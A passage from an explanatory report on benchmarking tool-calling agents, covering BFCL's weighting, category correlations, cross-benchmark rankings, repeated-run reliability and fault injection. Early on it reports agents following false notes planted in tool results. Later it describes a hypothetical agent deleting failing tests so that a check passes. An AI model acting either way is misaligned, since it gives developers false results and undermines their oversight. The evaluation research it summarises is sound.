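| xLAM 2 32B | 80.7% | −20.3 | 34.7% | 29.9% |
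| xLAM 2 70B | 79.2% | −17.8 | 38.6% | 22.3% |
| BitAgent Bounty 8B | 77.7% | −20.8 | 33.3% | 18.3% |
| xLAM 2 8B | 77.2% | −11.7 | 33.5% | 21.8% |
| xLAM 2 3B | 70.6% | −14.2 | 28.4% | 23.4% |
| Watt Tool 70B | 70.0% | −16.8 | 47.5% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 54.3% | −19.3 | 34.5% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 50.2% | −23.4 | 33.0% | 40.1% |
| ToolACE 2 8B | 46.7% | −16.8 | 47.2% | 32.0% |
| Watt Tool 8B | 45.2% | −10.2 | 37.7% | 17.3% |
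| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | −14.7 | 30.6% | 27.9% |

The changes in success are each model's worst across seven conditions, so the typical drop is smaller. The Qwen3 models' scores also varied more between runs than the other models' scores, so their figures are less certain. Even so, models with high BFCL scores were not much more robust. The two xLAM 2 models at the top of the table lost about as much as Qwen3 32B, which had started about 25 points lower.

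Models that followed more suggestions did not always lose more tasks. Watt Tool 8B followed confident users slightly more often than xLAM 2 32B did, but its worst drop was half as large. An agent can also follow a suggestion and still pass. Judging by the figures, xLAM 2 70B did this with the tool's note in about 19 of the 141 tasks it completed both with and without the note. BFCL's grading doesn't penalise an extra operation that leaves the final state correct, though in a company's systems the operation might expose private data.

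A new failure also doesn't always mean that the false statement fooled the agent. On average, models followed the tool's note in only 57% of the tasks that they passed without it and failed with it. Some of the other failures may be due to chance or confusion, but an agent could also fail because it stopped to ask about the contradiction, since BFCL's scripted user can't answer unexpected questions. It is also debatable whether an agent should ignore something that looks like company policy. Waqas and colleagues don't separate these cases, so it is unknown how much of the drop comes from the grading.

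Training on harmless changes gives only limited protection against misleading information. Zhou and colleagues tested three versions of the same 3-billion-parameter base model on items with misleading tools. The version trained only on unaltered examples succeeded on 18.8% of the items. The version trained on examples with reworded text and added tools scored 23.0%, and a version whose equally large training set also included misleading tools scored 30.3%.

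## Combining categories into one score and comparing rankings elsewhere

BFCL's categories range from one-line calls to web research, but its leaderboard ranks models by a single overall score. According to EvalScope, version 4 weights agentic tasks (web search and memory) at 40%, multi-turn tasks at 30%, and hand-written calls, live calls and irrelevance items at 10% each. In EvalScope's sample results, search and memory each make up half of the agentic score.

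### From six scores to one

xAI's Grok-4-1-fast-reasoning ranked fifth on the official leaderboard of 12 April 2026. LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark results, reproduces its scores in *BFCL* (2026).

| Part | Items | Weight | Grok's score | Points added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 200 (100 questions, asked twice) | 20% | 82.50 | 16.50 |
| Memory | 465 (155 questions, asked three times) | 20% | 53.98 | 10.80 |
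| Multi-turn | 800 | 30% | 58.87 | 17.66 |
| Hand-written calls | 1,150 | 10% | 88.27 | 8.83 |
| Live calls | 1,351 | 10% | 78.46 | 7.85 |
| Irrelevance | 1,124 | 10% | 79.43 | 7.94 |

The unrounded values in the last column add up to 69.57, the published total. The software documentation from Gorilla, the Berkeley project behind BFCL, doesn't list the weights. But the same calculation reproduces, to within 0.01, the official totals of all 12 models for which LLM Reference gives category scores, so the weights are almost certainly correct.

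The category weights don't depend on the number of items. The 100 search questions together count for twice as much as the 1,351 live items, so each search question has about 27 times the average weight of a live item. One more correct search answer adds 0.1 points to a model's total, which is more than the gap on the leaderboard between OpenAI's o3 in eighth place (63.05) and Grok-4 in ninth (62.97). Items within a category are also weighted unevenly. EvalScope's sample results imply that its software averages the simple Python, Java and JavaScript scores with equal weight, which would make each of the 50 JavaScript items count for eight times as much as each of the 400 Python items.

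A category's influence on the ranking also depends on how widely its scores vary. Among the 12 models, search scores range from 21.5% to 82.5%, enough to move the total by 12.2 points. Irrelevance scores range only from 67.0% to 89.1%, enough to move it by 2.2 points. Search has twice the weight of irrelevance but can move the total more than five times as much. Multi-turn tasks have the largest weight, but their range among these models can move the total by 12.0 points, slightly less than search.

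### The same results with equal weights

If the five parts of the formula counted equally, Grok's total would rise to 74.65. All the totals would rise, because single calls are easier than agentic tasks and would count for more, but some would rise much more than others.

| Model | Web search | Multi-turn | Official total | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 77.50 | 68.00 | 72.38 | 77.60 |
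| Grok-4-1-fast-reasoning | 82.50 | 58.87 | 69.57 | 74.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 58.00 | 44.88 | 56.73 | 64.89 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.50 | 28.12 | 55.87 | 64.09 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 50.50 | 44.62 | 52.15 | 65.49 |
| GPT-5-nano | 72.50 | 34.50 | 51.45 | 59.93 |
| Nanbeige4-3B-Thinking | 21.50 | 51.12 | 51.40 | 64.87 |

The first six of the 12 models keep their places. Lower down, GPT-5.2 falls behind both Qwen3-235B-Instruct and Nanbeige4-3B-Thinking, which has only 3 billion parameters. There is a good case for giving longer tasks more weight, because equal weights would give 60% of the total to single-turn items, on which most of these models already do well. But the results don't show that 40% and 30% are the right weights, so neither order is the correct one.

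Models with nearly equal totals can have very different category scores. The official totals of GPT-5-nano and Nanbeige4-3B-Thinking differ by 0.05 points, placing them 24th and 25th. But GPT-5-nano scores 51 points higher on web search, while Nanbeige scores almost 17 points higher on multi-turn tasks and 20 points higher on live calls. The two models are therefore not interchangeable for a company that wants a research assistant or one that wants an agent to update customer accounts. A company that knows its task can look at the relevant category score instead of the total.

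### Other scores called BFCL v4

Some scores published as BFCL v4 are not comparable with the official ones. According to Gorilla's documentation, the software counts any category the tester didn't run as zero in the overall score. The search tasks require an account with a commercial search service, and without enough credit the results may all be zeros, according to EvalScope. Leaving out web search would lower Grok's total from 69.57 to 53.07.

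LLM Reference also lists results from developers' own tests, separately from the official scores, and records what the developers disclose. Sarvam, an Indian AI company, left out three live items and allowed up to 20 steps for each user message. Another developer ran its model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Aleph Alpha used its own evaluation software and reports scores of 61.4 for one version of its Kolibri-1 model and 60.4 for another that stores the same weights in a different format.

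Nanbeige's developer reports a score of 56.5 for a newer version, Nanbeige4.1-3B. This would put the small model just above GPT-5.2's official score, but LLM Reference does not list the harness used. The newer version may be ahead, since the older one is already within five points of GPT-5.2 on the official leaderboard, but confirming this would require testing Nanbeige4.1-3B and GPT-5.2 under the same conditions.

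### Twenty categories in seven groups

Whatever the weights, an average of many categories gives a broad picture only if the categories measure different things. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) examined whether they do in 22 benchmarks, including BFCL, for which they had results from 109 models.

They began by comparing how each pair of BFCL categories ranks the models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two categories put the models in the same order, 0 means that the two orders are unrelated, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. A clustering program then merged the most strongly correlated categories, step by step. It reduced 20 categories to seven groups:

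- multi-function calling (six categories);
- dialogue and multi-turn tasks (five categories);
- simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript;
- web search, with and without text snippets;
- format sensitivity;
- hand-written irrelevance items;
- live irrelevance items.

The listed sizes add up to 19 and none of the labels refers to memory, so it is uncertain exactly which categories belong to each group. The number of groups, seven, also depends on how strong a correlation the program requires to merge two groups. The two search categories have a correlation of 0.91, which is easy to explain because they appear to use the same questions. The three programming languages reach 0.84, so a model's score on simple Java calls adds little information beyond its Python score.

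Live irrelevance is unusual because it correlates negatively with most other categories. Models that score well on making calls tend to score worse on recognizing when not to make one. Some models may call tools too readily, which helps them in categories that require a call but hurts them here. The grading fault described earlier could also explain the pattern, since it treats calls that the harness can't read as correct decisions not to call. The correlation alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but manually checking some low-scoring models' outputs could.

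Sha and Zhao also prove a limit on averages of this kind. Suppose two scores have the same spread and a correlation of $\rho$. Their average then has a correlation with each of them of

$$\frac{1+\rho}{\sqrt{2+2\rho}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}.$$

If two scores have a correlation of 0.96, their equally weighted average has a correlation of 0.99 with each, so little information about either is lost. If their correlation is −0.21, the average's correlation with each is only 0.63. Giving one score more weight raises the average's correlation with that score but lowers it with the other, so no weighting can do better for both. Sha and Zhao don't publish the individual correlations for live irrelevance, so the loss for BFCL is unknown. But a model's restraint is clearly one of the things readers should look up separately.

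### An effective dimension of 1.5

The second analysis used individual items. It started from a table with a row for each item and a column for each model, containing 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Sha and Zhao subtracted each item's average, which removes the difference between easy and hard items and leaves the differences between models. A standard mathematical procedure then splits these differences into components, each a separate pattern of strengths and weaknesses. If $\lambda_i$ is the share of the total variation that component $i$ accounts for, the effective dimension is

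$$\text{ED} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

If every item separated the models in the same way, one component would account for all the variation and the result would be 1. Four equally important components would give 4. On BFCL, the largest component accounts for 81% of the variation, which alone gives $1/0.81^2$, or about 1.5, and the other components are too small to change this much. Random passes and failures in a table of this size would give about 98.

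For comparison, SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, has an effective dimension of 7.9. BigCodeBench, which tests practical programming, has 28.9, although its designers describe it as a test of one kind of task. Sha and Zhao therefore conclude that a list of categories is a poor guide to how much a benchmark measures. A test of one ability should have one main component, so they consider a low figure a problem only when people use the test as if it covered many abilities.

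The BFCL figure may not represent the whole benchmark. It comes from a table of 1,000 items, about a fifth of BFCL. Sha and Zhao describe their data as covering 20 categories, but BFCL also has exactly 1,000 hand-written Python calls. If Sha and Zhao analysed only those calls, we would expect one component to dominate, and the result doesn't apply to memory, search or multi-turn tasks.

The method also leaves each model's overall strength in the data. On SWE-bench Verified, the largest component has a correlation of 0.999 with the share of tasks solved. When Sha and Zhao removed each model's average as well, BFCL's effective dimension rose to 3.6. Counting only the components stronger than those in randomised data gives three for both BFCL and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with an effective dimension of 6.2. Another counting rule gives eight for BFCL and six for LiveCodeBench.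 BFCL is therefore clearly narrower than BigCodeBench, but whether it is the narrowest of the large benchmarks depends on the method.

Because the items overlap so much, a short version of BFCL can produce almost the same ranking. With 8% of the items, about 97.5% of all pairs of models were in the same order as on the full set. *Beyond Outcomes* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) predicted scores on 800 BFCL tasks from only 20. Judging by the number, these were probably the multi-turn tasks. The program used an agent's results on the 20 tasks and six facts about how it worked, such as the number of steps it took, the share of its calls that failed, and whether it checked its changes afterwards. It learned from some of the 109 models and predicted the scores of others with smaller errors than five rival methods.

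A developer who tests a new version every week could save a lot of money this way. But the short test predicts only scores on the rest of BFCL, and any fault in the full benchmark carries over to the prediction. Guo and colleagues also cite a study in which such predictions became less accurate for models that differed greatly from those seen before.

### What a correlation between categories can prove

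Function-calling abilities may be correlated across models because developers tend to improve many skills at once as they build larger models and train them longer. A set of 109 models that includes both weak and strong ones will therefore show high correlations even between separate abilities. Similarly, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children of different ages because older children are taller and know more words, but this doesn't imply that a tall six-year-old knows more words than a short one. Sha and Zhao make the same reservation about their results.

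They found a clear example of this on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks openly available models. Across all 4,576 models, scores in mathematics and in multi-step reasoning about stories had a correlation of about 0.5. In a selected group of 188 well-known models, the correlation was −0.64, so the sign depends on which models the researchers include. A buyer choosing among a few strong models should therefore not rely on a correlation calculated from a mixture of weak and strong ones.

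Among the 12 official BFCL entries, the rank correlation between web search and multi-turn tasks is 0.02, and between web search and live calls it is −0.41. With so few models, even −0.41 could easily be due to chance. Selection also pushes the correlations down, because all 12 models have total scores between 48 and 73, and a model that is weak at search can only reach that range by doing well at something else. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that a model that does well on one part of BFCL will do well on another.

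A low correlation doesn't prove that two categories measure separate abilities either, because chance and grading errors weaken every correlation involving a category with few items or a faulty grader. Training experiments give better evidence, because they show whether a change that improves one ability also improves the other. In the earlier experiment, training raised a model's memory score by 30 points with one type of store and by 2 points with another, which suggests that the two scores depend partly on different skills, however closely they are correlated across models.

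### Model order on other test sets

A buyer also needs to know whether a ranking holds outside the benchmark that produced it. Agarwal and colleagues ran eight models on six data sets with the same software and found that no model was best on all six. The results below come from two other collections and BFCL's multi-turn tasks, which they scored one turn at a time.

| Model | BFCL multi-turn | FunReason-MT | Glaive |
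|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.3% | 59.9% | 88.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 68.0% | 11.8% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 65.3% | 50.6% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 59.7% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.3-chat | 62.0% | 57.4% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.7% | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 58.0% | 44.2% | 87.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 39.3% | 58.3% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4 ranks first in all three columns, but the order below it changes a lot. Kimi-K2.5 is second on BFCL and last by a wide margin on FunReason-MT. Qwen-3.5-9B is last on BFCL and third on FunReason-MT. The rank correlation between these two columns is only 0.10, even though FunReason-MT uses BFCL-style simulated services.

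Part of the change may come from the grading. For BFCL's multi-turn tasks, the software ran the calls and checked the resulting state, so a model could make one call, read the result and continue. For FunReason-MT, the software compared the model's calls with a reference list in a fixed order. A model that opened a folder and waited for confirmation before reading the file could fail only because it waited, which might explain Kimi's result. Even so, someone choosing a model by the published percentages alone would pick a different one depending on the data set.

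The Glaive column is less informative because every model answered nearly three quarters of the requests correctly, and the best and worst scores differ by only 4.6 points. The BFCL column covers only 150 turns, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance, but the gap of almost 29 points between Kimi and Qwen is too large for chance to explain.

*On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) compares results across benchmarks from different research groups. It comes from CoreThink, which sells a reasoning system included in the comparison, so its claims about that system need independent confirmation. The results for other companies' models are still useful.

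| Model | tau2-bench telecom | BFCL version 3, base multi-turn | ACEBench agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.7 | 33.5 | 32.5 |
| Kimi-K2 | 65.8 | 60.5 | 65.0 |
| o3 | 58.2 | 44.0 | 63.3 |
| o4-mini | 46.5 | 53.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 45.6 | 53.5 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.5 | 44.0 | 40.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.2 | 35.0 | 63.4 |

GPT-5 leads on tau2-bench's telecom tasks by more than 30 points and comes last on the other two tests. Its low BFCL score is probably not a copying error, since GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano also do badly on the official multi-turn tasks. The rank correlation between the telecom and BFCL columns is 0.05 with GPT-5 and 0.70 without it. A single model can therefore change whether two benchmarks appear to agree, and with only seven models, neither correlation is reliable.

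The comparison also takes most of its scores from another paper, so the models didn't all run under the same conditions. Six models have exactly the same airline and retail scores on tau-bench as on tau2-bench, which suggests that someone entered one set of results twice. Those columns can't count as evidence that the two benchmarks agree.

The paper also introduces MAVEN, a benchmark of 100 mathematics and physics problems. The agent must use tools for every calculation and may make only one call in each response. GPT-4.1 judges the results. CoreThink's system, which adds a layer of planning and checking to the open model gpt-oss-120b, solved 71%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 70%. GPT-5 came last of the eight systems with 32%.

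GPT-5's score rose to 66% without further training when CoreThink placed its own layer around the model, so the original result doesn't show that GPT-5 was poor at mathematics. MAVEN's rules may explain much of that result, because a model breaks them if it does a simple sum itself or makes two calls at once. The evaluation software tries to reconstruct a valid sequence of calls in such cases, but according to the paper, this doesn't remove the whole penalty. MAVEN therefore measures how well a model follows a particular procedure as well as how well it solves problems, and few companies would impose the same procedure on their agents.

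### Predicting results in real use

These comparisons still only compare tests with each other. None of the studies discussed here measures how well BFCL rankings match rankings on MCP benchmarks, or whether models with higher BFCL scores cause fewer failures for real users. Comparing BFCL scores with failures in real use would provide the kind of outside evidence that Cronbach and Meehl asked for, and that comparison matters most to a company about to deploy an agent.

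Such a study would need many models, because with only eight, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.74 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A company could build the same agent on 20 models, assign incoming requests to them at random, and have people check a sample of the completed work. If the company instead gave its hardest requests to its best model, that model would look worse than it is. The study should also compare how well BFCL's total and its separate category scores predict failures. If the multi-turn score alone predicted them better than the total, a company would have little reason to use the total.

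Some important differences between agents, such as how often they cheat, wouldn't show up in a function-calling score. If a developer asks an agent to repair a program until all the tests pass, it could delete the tests that fail. The tool name and arguments would be valid, and a grader that checked only for failing tests would pass the run. An agent that is better at using tools might find more ways to cheat. None of the six parts of BFCL's total measures how often a model cheats, so a buyer would need a separate test.

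## Repeated runs, accumulated errors and recovery from faults

A customer who asks an agent for the same thing twice may get different results, because a model's output varies from run to run and a small difference early in a conversation can lead to different function calls later. Measuring this variation requires running the same tasks repeatedly.

### Average success and pass^k

Average success is the share of all attempts that succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k as a stricter measure for jobs such as customer service, where an agent has to handle the same kind of request again and again. They run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded, and average it over the tasks:

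$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

If an agent completes a task in 8 of 10 runs, 28 of the 45 possible pairs of runs consist of two successes, so the estimate of pass^2, the probability that two runs both succeed, is 62%. Squaring the 80% success rate gives 64%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that squaring gives an estimate that is too high on average. The difference grows with the number of runs that must all succeed. For pass^5, counting combinations of runs gives 22%, while raising 80% to the fifth power gives 33%.

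An agent's pass^k can't be calculated from its average success rate, because two agents with the same average can have different pass^k scores. For example, one agent might succeed with probability 0.8 on every task, while another always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest.

| Measure | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass^8 (all eight attempts succeed) | 17% | 80% |
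| pass@8 (at least one of eight succeeds) | Almost 100% | 80% |

The similarly named pass@k makes the erratic agent look better. It suits programming problems, where a developer can generate several solutions and keep one that passes the tests, but a customer can't have an agent buy shares eight times and keep the best attempt. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) adds that on a test that never changes, pass@k equals the success rate of a program that stores one successful run and replays it blindly.

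Real agents fall between the two extremes. In the original tau-bench tests, GPT-4o averaged about 61% on retail tasks and had a pass^8 of about 25%. An agent with a 61% chance of success on each task would have had a pass^8 of only 2%, so GPT-4o must have been dependable on some tasks. Coding agents show the same mixture. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one agent five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on 16. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a weaker agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83, always solved 10 and had mixed results on 35.

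Repeated runs can also show whether a model has become more consistent or can solve new tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on about 500 business tasks in five areas. Average success rose by 4 to 14.5 points, depending on the area, but the share of tasks the model solved at least once in 20 attempts hardly changed. The training apparently made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already sometimes do, which a company might value more than a few newly solvable tasks.

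### Five runs of the same airline tasks

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each of 26 airline tasks from tau-bench. They left out the benchmark's other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them. Their leaderboard, Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, gives each agent's average success and a score for how consistent its outcomes are.

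Every consistency score in the leaderboard's March 2026 version is a whole number of tasks divided by 26, so the score appears to be the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome. Together, this share and average success limit the possible values of pass^5. The paper now uses a different formula for consistency, after readers found a mistake in an earlier one.

| Average success | Tasks with the same outcome in all five runs | Possible range of pass^5 |
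|---|---|---|
| 83.1% | 20 of 26 | 65–77% |
| 80.8% | 17 of 26 | 54–65% |
| 78.5% | 13 of 26 | 38–50% |
| 59.2% | 17 of 26 | 35–50% |

The agent in the first row succeeded in 108 of 130 runs. Its six tasks with mixed outcomes can account for between 6 and 24 of those successes, so the rest must come from 17 to 20 tasks that it always solved.

The agents averaging 80.8% and 78.5% have pass^5 ranges that don't overlap, although their averages differ by only 2.3 points. The agent averaging 59.2% may complete as many tasks in all five runs as the one averaging 78.5%. With only 26 tasks, each task is worth almost four percentage points, so these comparisons could change on a larger set.

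Another agent on the leaderboard had the same outcome in all five runs on 18 tasks, but it succeeded in only 32.1% of its runs, so it must have failed every run on most of those 18 tasks.

Newer benchmarks have begun to report results from repeated runs alongside averages. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts tau2-bench to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by average success, so a score of 1 means perfect consistency. On CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants, Qwen3-32B averages 47% and GPT-4.1 averages 46%, but their pass^3 scores are 31% and 37%. The same calculation gives ratios of 0.66 and 0.80, so GPT-4.1 is clearly more dependable despite its slightly lower average.

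### Small errors in long tasks

Repetition also occurs within a task, because an agent may need many correct calls to finish it. Suppose a task requires 20 calls and the agent gets each one right with probability 0.98. If the errors are independent and the agent never repairs one, the chance of completing the task is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67.$$

If errors are independent and any error fails the task, a model that gets 98% of calls right would complete about 67% of tasks that need 20 calls. At 95% per call, it would complete only 36%. A model with an excellent score on single calls could therefore fail a third or more of long tasks.

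But the result depends heavily on both assumptions. Suppose an agent makes no errors on 90% of tasks but gets only 80% of calls right on the other 10%, perhaps because it misunderstands one of the tools. Its average accuracy is still 98% per call, yet it completes about 90% of the 20-call tasks because its errors are concentrated in a few of them. Repairs also help, since an agent that fixes half of its errors before they do any harm has an effective error rate of 1% per call and completes about 82% of the tasks.

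### Calls that follow a mistake

An early mistake can also make later calls wrong, such as when an agent looks up the wrong customer and then changes that customer's order. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with artificial tasks of up to eight calls. Each tool takes a number and returns another, and the agent must choose the next tool based on whether that number is odd or even.

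The researchers tested each model under two conditions. In one, they gave it a correct record of the earlier calls before each new call. In the other, it had to continue from its own calls, including any mistakes. On six-call tasks, Llama-3.1-8B got 57% of calls right with a correct record and 18% with its own. For ALLaM-2-7B, the figures were 47.5% and 15%. Results on single-call tasks were the same under both conditions because there were no earlier calls.

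These are small models, and larger ones rarely made the first mistake. Qwen3.6-27B made no errors in 298 calls. Llama 3.3 70B showed no measurable loss of accuracy on four-call tasks, but six of its seven errors there came on the last call and so could not affect later ones. On six-call tasks, its own mistakes reduced its accuracy by 19%, though it attempted only 12 such tasks.

The scoring exaggerates how much a first mistake harms later calls. None of the 869 calls that followed a first mistake counted as correct. The tools calculate their results with hidden constants, so an agent that has made a mistake can't work out the numbers in the reference answer, and it would continue to fail even if it noticed the mistake and tried to correct it.

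When Noorain and colleagues instead accepted any call that continued correctly from the number the agent actually had, accuracy after a mistake was only 15% lower in relative terms for Llama-3.1-8B and 32% lower for ALLaM-2-7B. Both estimates are uncertain (the interval for ALLaM runs from 7% to 50%), but they show that most of the apparent drop in accuracy came from comparing the agent's calls with a reference path it could no longer reach.

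Noorain and colleagues expect the same problem wherever a grader compares calls with a fixed reference. They haven't tested BFCL, where mistakes may be easier to correct, because an agent that has used an old share price can look the price up again. But a score based on such a comparison is poor evidence of whether an agent can recover from errors, since the grading method may make recovery impossible.

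### The first call that cannot run

*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun et al., 2026) doesn't use reference paths. Its program goes through an agent's calls in order and finds the first that can't run, for instance because the tool doesn't exist, an argument has the wrong type, or an identifier matches nothing in the system. It then checks whether the agent completed the task anyway. In one example, an agent tries to delete a contact using a phone number instead of the contact's identifier. The tool rejects the call, the agent looks up the identifier, and the second attempt works.

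The study covers 6,768 runs with three models and four agent designs. The tasks come from BFCL version 3, ToolSandbox (another benchmark with simulated services), and the airline and retail domains of τ³-bench, the successor to tau2-bench. The results below are for GPT-5.4 with three of the designs. The first decides each step as it goes, the second writes a plan and then follows it, and the third has a language model check the plan before acting on it.

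| Benchmark | Agent design | Runs with a call that could not run | Share of those that still succeeded | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL version 3 | Step by step | 61 of 200 | 0% | 61% |
| BFCL version 3 | Unchecked plan | 106 of 200 | 88% | 94% |
| BFCL version 3 | Checked plan | 12 of 200 | 0% | 94% |
| ToolSandbox | Step by step | 52 of 200 | 27% | 59% |
| ToolSandbox | Unchecked plan | 103 of 200 | 73% | 69% |
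| ToolSandbox | Checked plan | 13 of 200 | 15% | 63% |
| τ³-bench | Step by step | 9 of 164 | 22% | 43% |
| τ³-bench | Unchecked plan | 12 of 164 | 25% | 51% |
| τ³-bench | Checked plan | 11 of 164 | 27% | 46% |

On BFCL, the step-by-step agent failed every task in which it made an invalid call, while the agent with an unchecked plan usually completed such tasks, although both used the same model. In a more extreme case, Llama-4 Maverick with an unchecked plan made an invalid call in 190 of 200 runs but completed 138 of those tasks. Multiplying per-call accuracies would have predicted almost no successes. An agent's recovery rate therefore depends greatly on how developers build it, as well as on the model.

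The two planning agents have the same success rate on BFCL, but a company might strongly prefer the one that checks its plan because it makes fewer invalid calls. A rejected call does little harm in a simulation, but in a real system it may trigger a security alert or use up one of a limited number of attempts. On τ³-bench, however, checking the plan made no clear difference to the number of invalid calls. In a separate τ³-bench test, using GPT-5.4 to check plans up to five times added about three minutes and 40,700 tokens (pieces of text) per task.

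On τ³-bench, the step-by-step agent failed about 57% of the tasks, but over 90% of those failures contained no call that the system rejected. An agent can cancel the wrong reservation with a valid call, for example. It can also refund a ticket against the airline's policy if the tool itself doesn't enforce that policy.

Rezaeian and colleagues ran each task once with each combination of model and design, so their data can't show how often the same agent would recover from the same error. They also studied errors that arose naturally, which makes the designs harder to compare because one agent may have made more serious errors than another.

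### Error messages and silent faults

Researchers can control the trouble by causing it themselves, a method called fault injection. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, applied it to 24 of BFCL's multi-turn tasks, with two models each from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. In each affected run, the software introduced one of four faults:

- a timeout, in which the tool returns an error instead of a result;
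- a missing tool, which the software reports as unavailable;
- a renamed parameter, which makes the tool reject the call;
- a silent wrong value, in which the call succeeds but the result is false.

A false result has the same form as the real one. The software might change a number by 20–60% or leave an item out of a list. If Acme's price is 227.16, for example, the tool might return 159.01.

Of the 1,920 runs, 1,694 were usable. In the rest, the agent never called the tool chosen for the fault. A language model judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, and its judgments matched a human's on 86% of a sample. Kraishan measured recovery by checking whether the run ended in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model.

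| Fault | Treated the result as a problem | Reached the same final state | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Silent wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

The first row gives the baseline for recovery: two fault-free runs by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A 60% recovery rate after a timeout is therefore close to normal. Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. Kraishan attributes this to the loss of a capability that no retry can restore, but also describes later calls as working normally.

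An error message and a silent fault test different abilities. An agent can respond to "Error: request timed out" without understanding the task. It has reason to doubt a price of 159.01 only if it compares the price with something else, such as an earlier quotation or the total value of the customer's shares. Sometimes there is nothing to compare it with, and even a careful person would accept the price. The 58.8% detection rate therefore shouldn't be judged against 100%, and the study doesn't report how many of the false values an agent could have recognised.

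The measure of recovery can also miss a silent fault. If the customer only asked for the price of Acme, the agent reports the wrong price, 159.01, and the account stays the same. The final state then matches that of a fault-free run, even though the customer was misinformed. This explains how agents could overlook about 40% of the false values and still reach the fault-free state as often as they did after a timeout.

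Kraishan also recorded whether the agent's next action differed from the one that had failed, but reports the results by model rather than by fault. The share of next actions that differed ranged from 66% for DeepSeek-V3 to 93% for the reasoning version of Qwen3. A higher share isn't necessarily better, since repeating the same call is often the right response to a timeout. Across the three model families, the reasoning versions changed their next action 10.4 percentage points more often than the ordinary versions and detected problems 9.3 points less often, but recovered at about the same rate.

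An extra instruction to check every result did not help two Claude models notice false values. They noticed 60.6% without it and 59.6% with it. Developers may get more from software that checks whether values are plausible before they reach the model.

Rabanser and colleagues also injected faults, giving each call a 20% chance of an error such as a timeout or a failed login. Most agents kept nearly all of their normal accuracy on the airline tasks, which fits Kraishan's finding that agents cope well with visible errors. Real timeouts can be harder to handle, because an order to buy shares may go through even though the confirmation never arrives, and an agent that retries will buy them twice. Kraishan's faults never leave the simulated system in such a half-finished state.

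### The sampling error of a score

Even a perfectly graded score is uncertain, because a benchmark contains only a sample of the possible tasks. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A score of 80% on BFCL's 100 search questions has a standard error of 4 points, as does a score of 54% on its 155 memory questions. The 95% margin of error for both is about 8 points either way.

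Treating all 465 memory items, which repeat each question for three stores, as independent would reduce the standard error to 2.3 points. But a question that is hard with one store is probably hard with the others, so the repetitions add less information than new questions would. If $\rho$ is the correlation between a model's results on two versions of the same question, $n$ questions asked $m$ times are worth

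$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5, the 465 items are worth about 233, and the standard error is 3.3 points. With a correlation of 1, they are worth only 155. The true uncertainty may be greater still, because all the questions draw on just five conversation histories. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* warns that error margins that ignore such links between tasks can miss the true value more than half the time.

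The overall score is therefore uncertain too. For Grok-4-1-fast-reasoning, whose official total is 69.57, combining the standard errors of the six parts gives a standard error of about 1.2 points. This estimate is probably too low, because it counts each search and memory question once and treats the multi-turn tasks as independent. Gaps of less than a tenth of a point, such as the one between o3 and Grok-4, are too small to show which model is better.

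Running the benchmark again removes only part of this uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu separate the variation between tasks, $\tau^2$, from the average variation between runs of the same task, $w$. With $M$ tasks and $N$ runs of each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\tau^2 + w/N}{M}.$$

On 100 tasks with one run each, the erratic and steady agents' scores both have a standard error of 4 points. With ten runs of each task, the erratic agent's standard error falls to 1.3 points, because all of its variation comes from chance in individual runs. The steady agent's standard error stays at 4 points, because it gets the same score every time and more runs don't show whether a different set of 100 tasks would have been easier.

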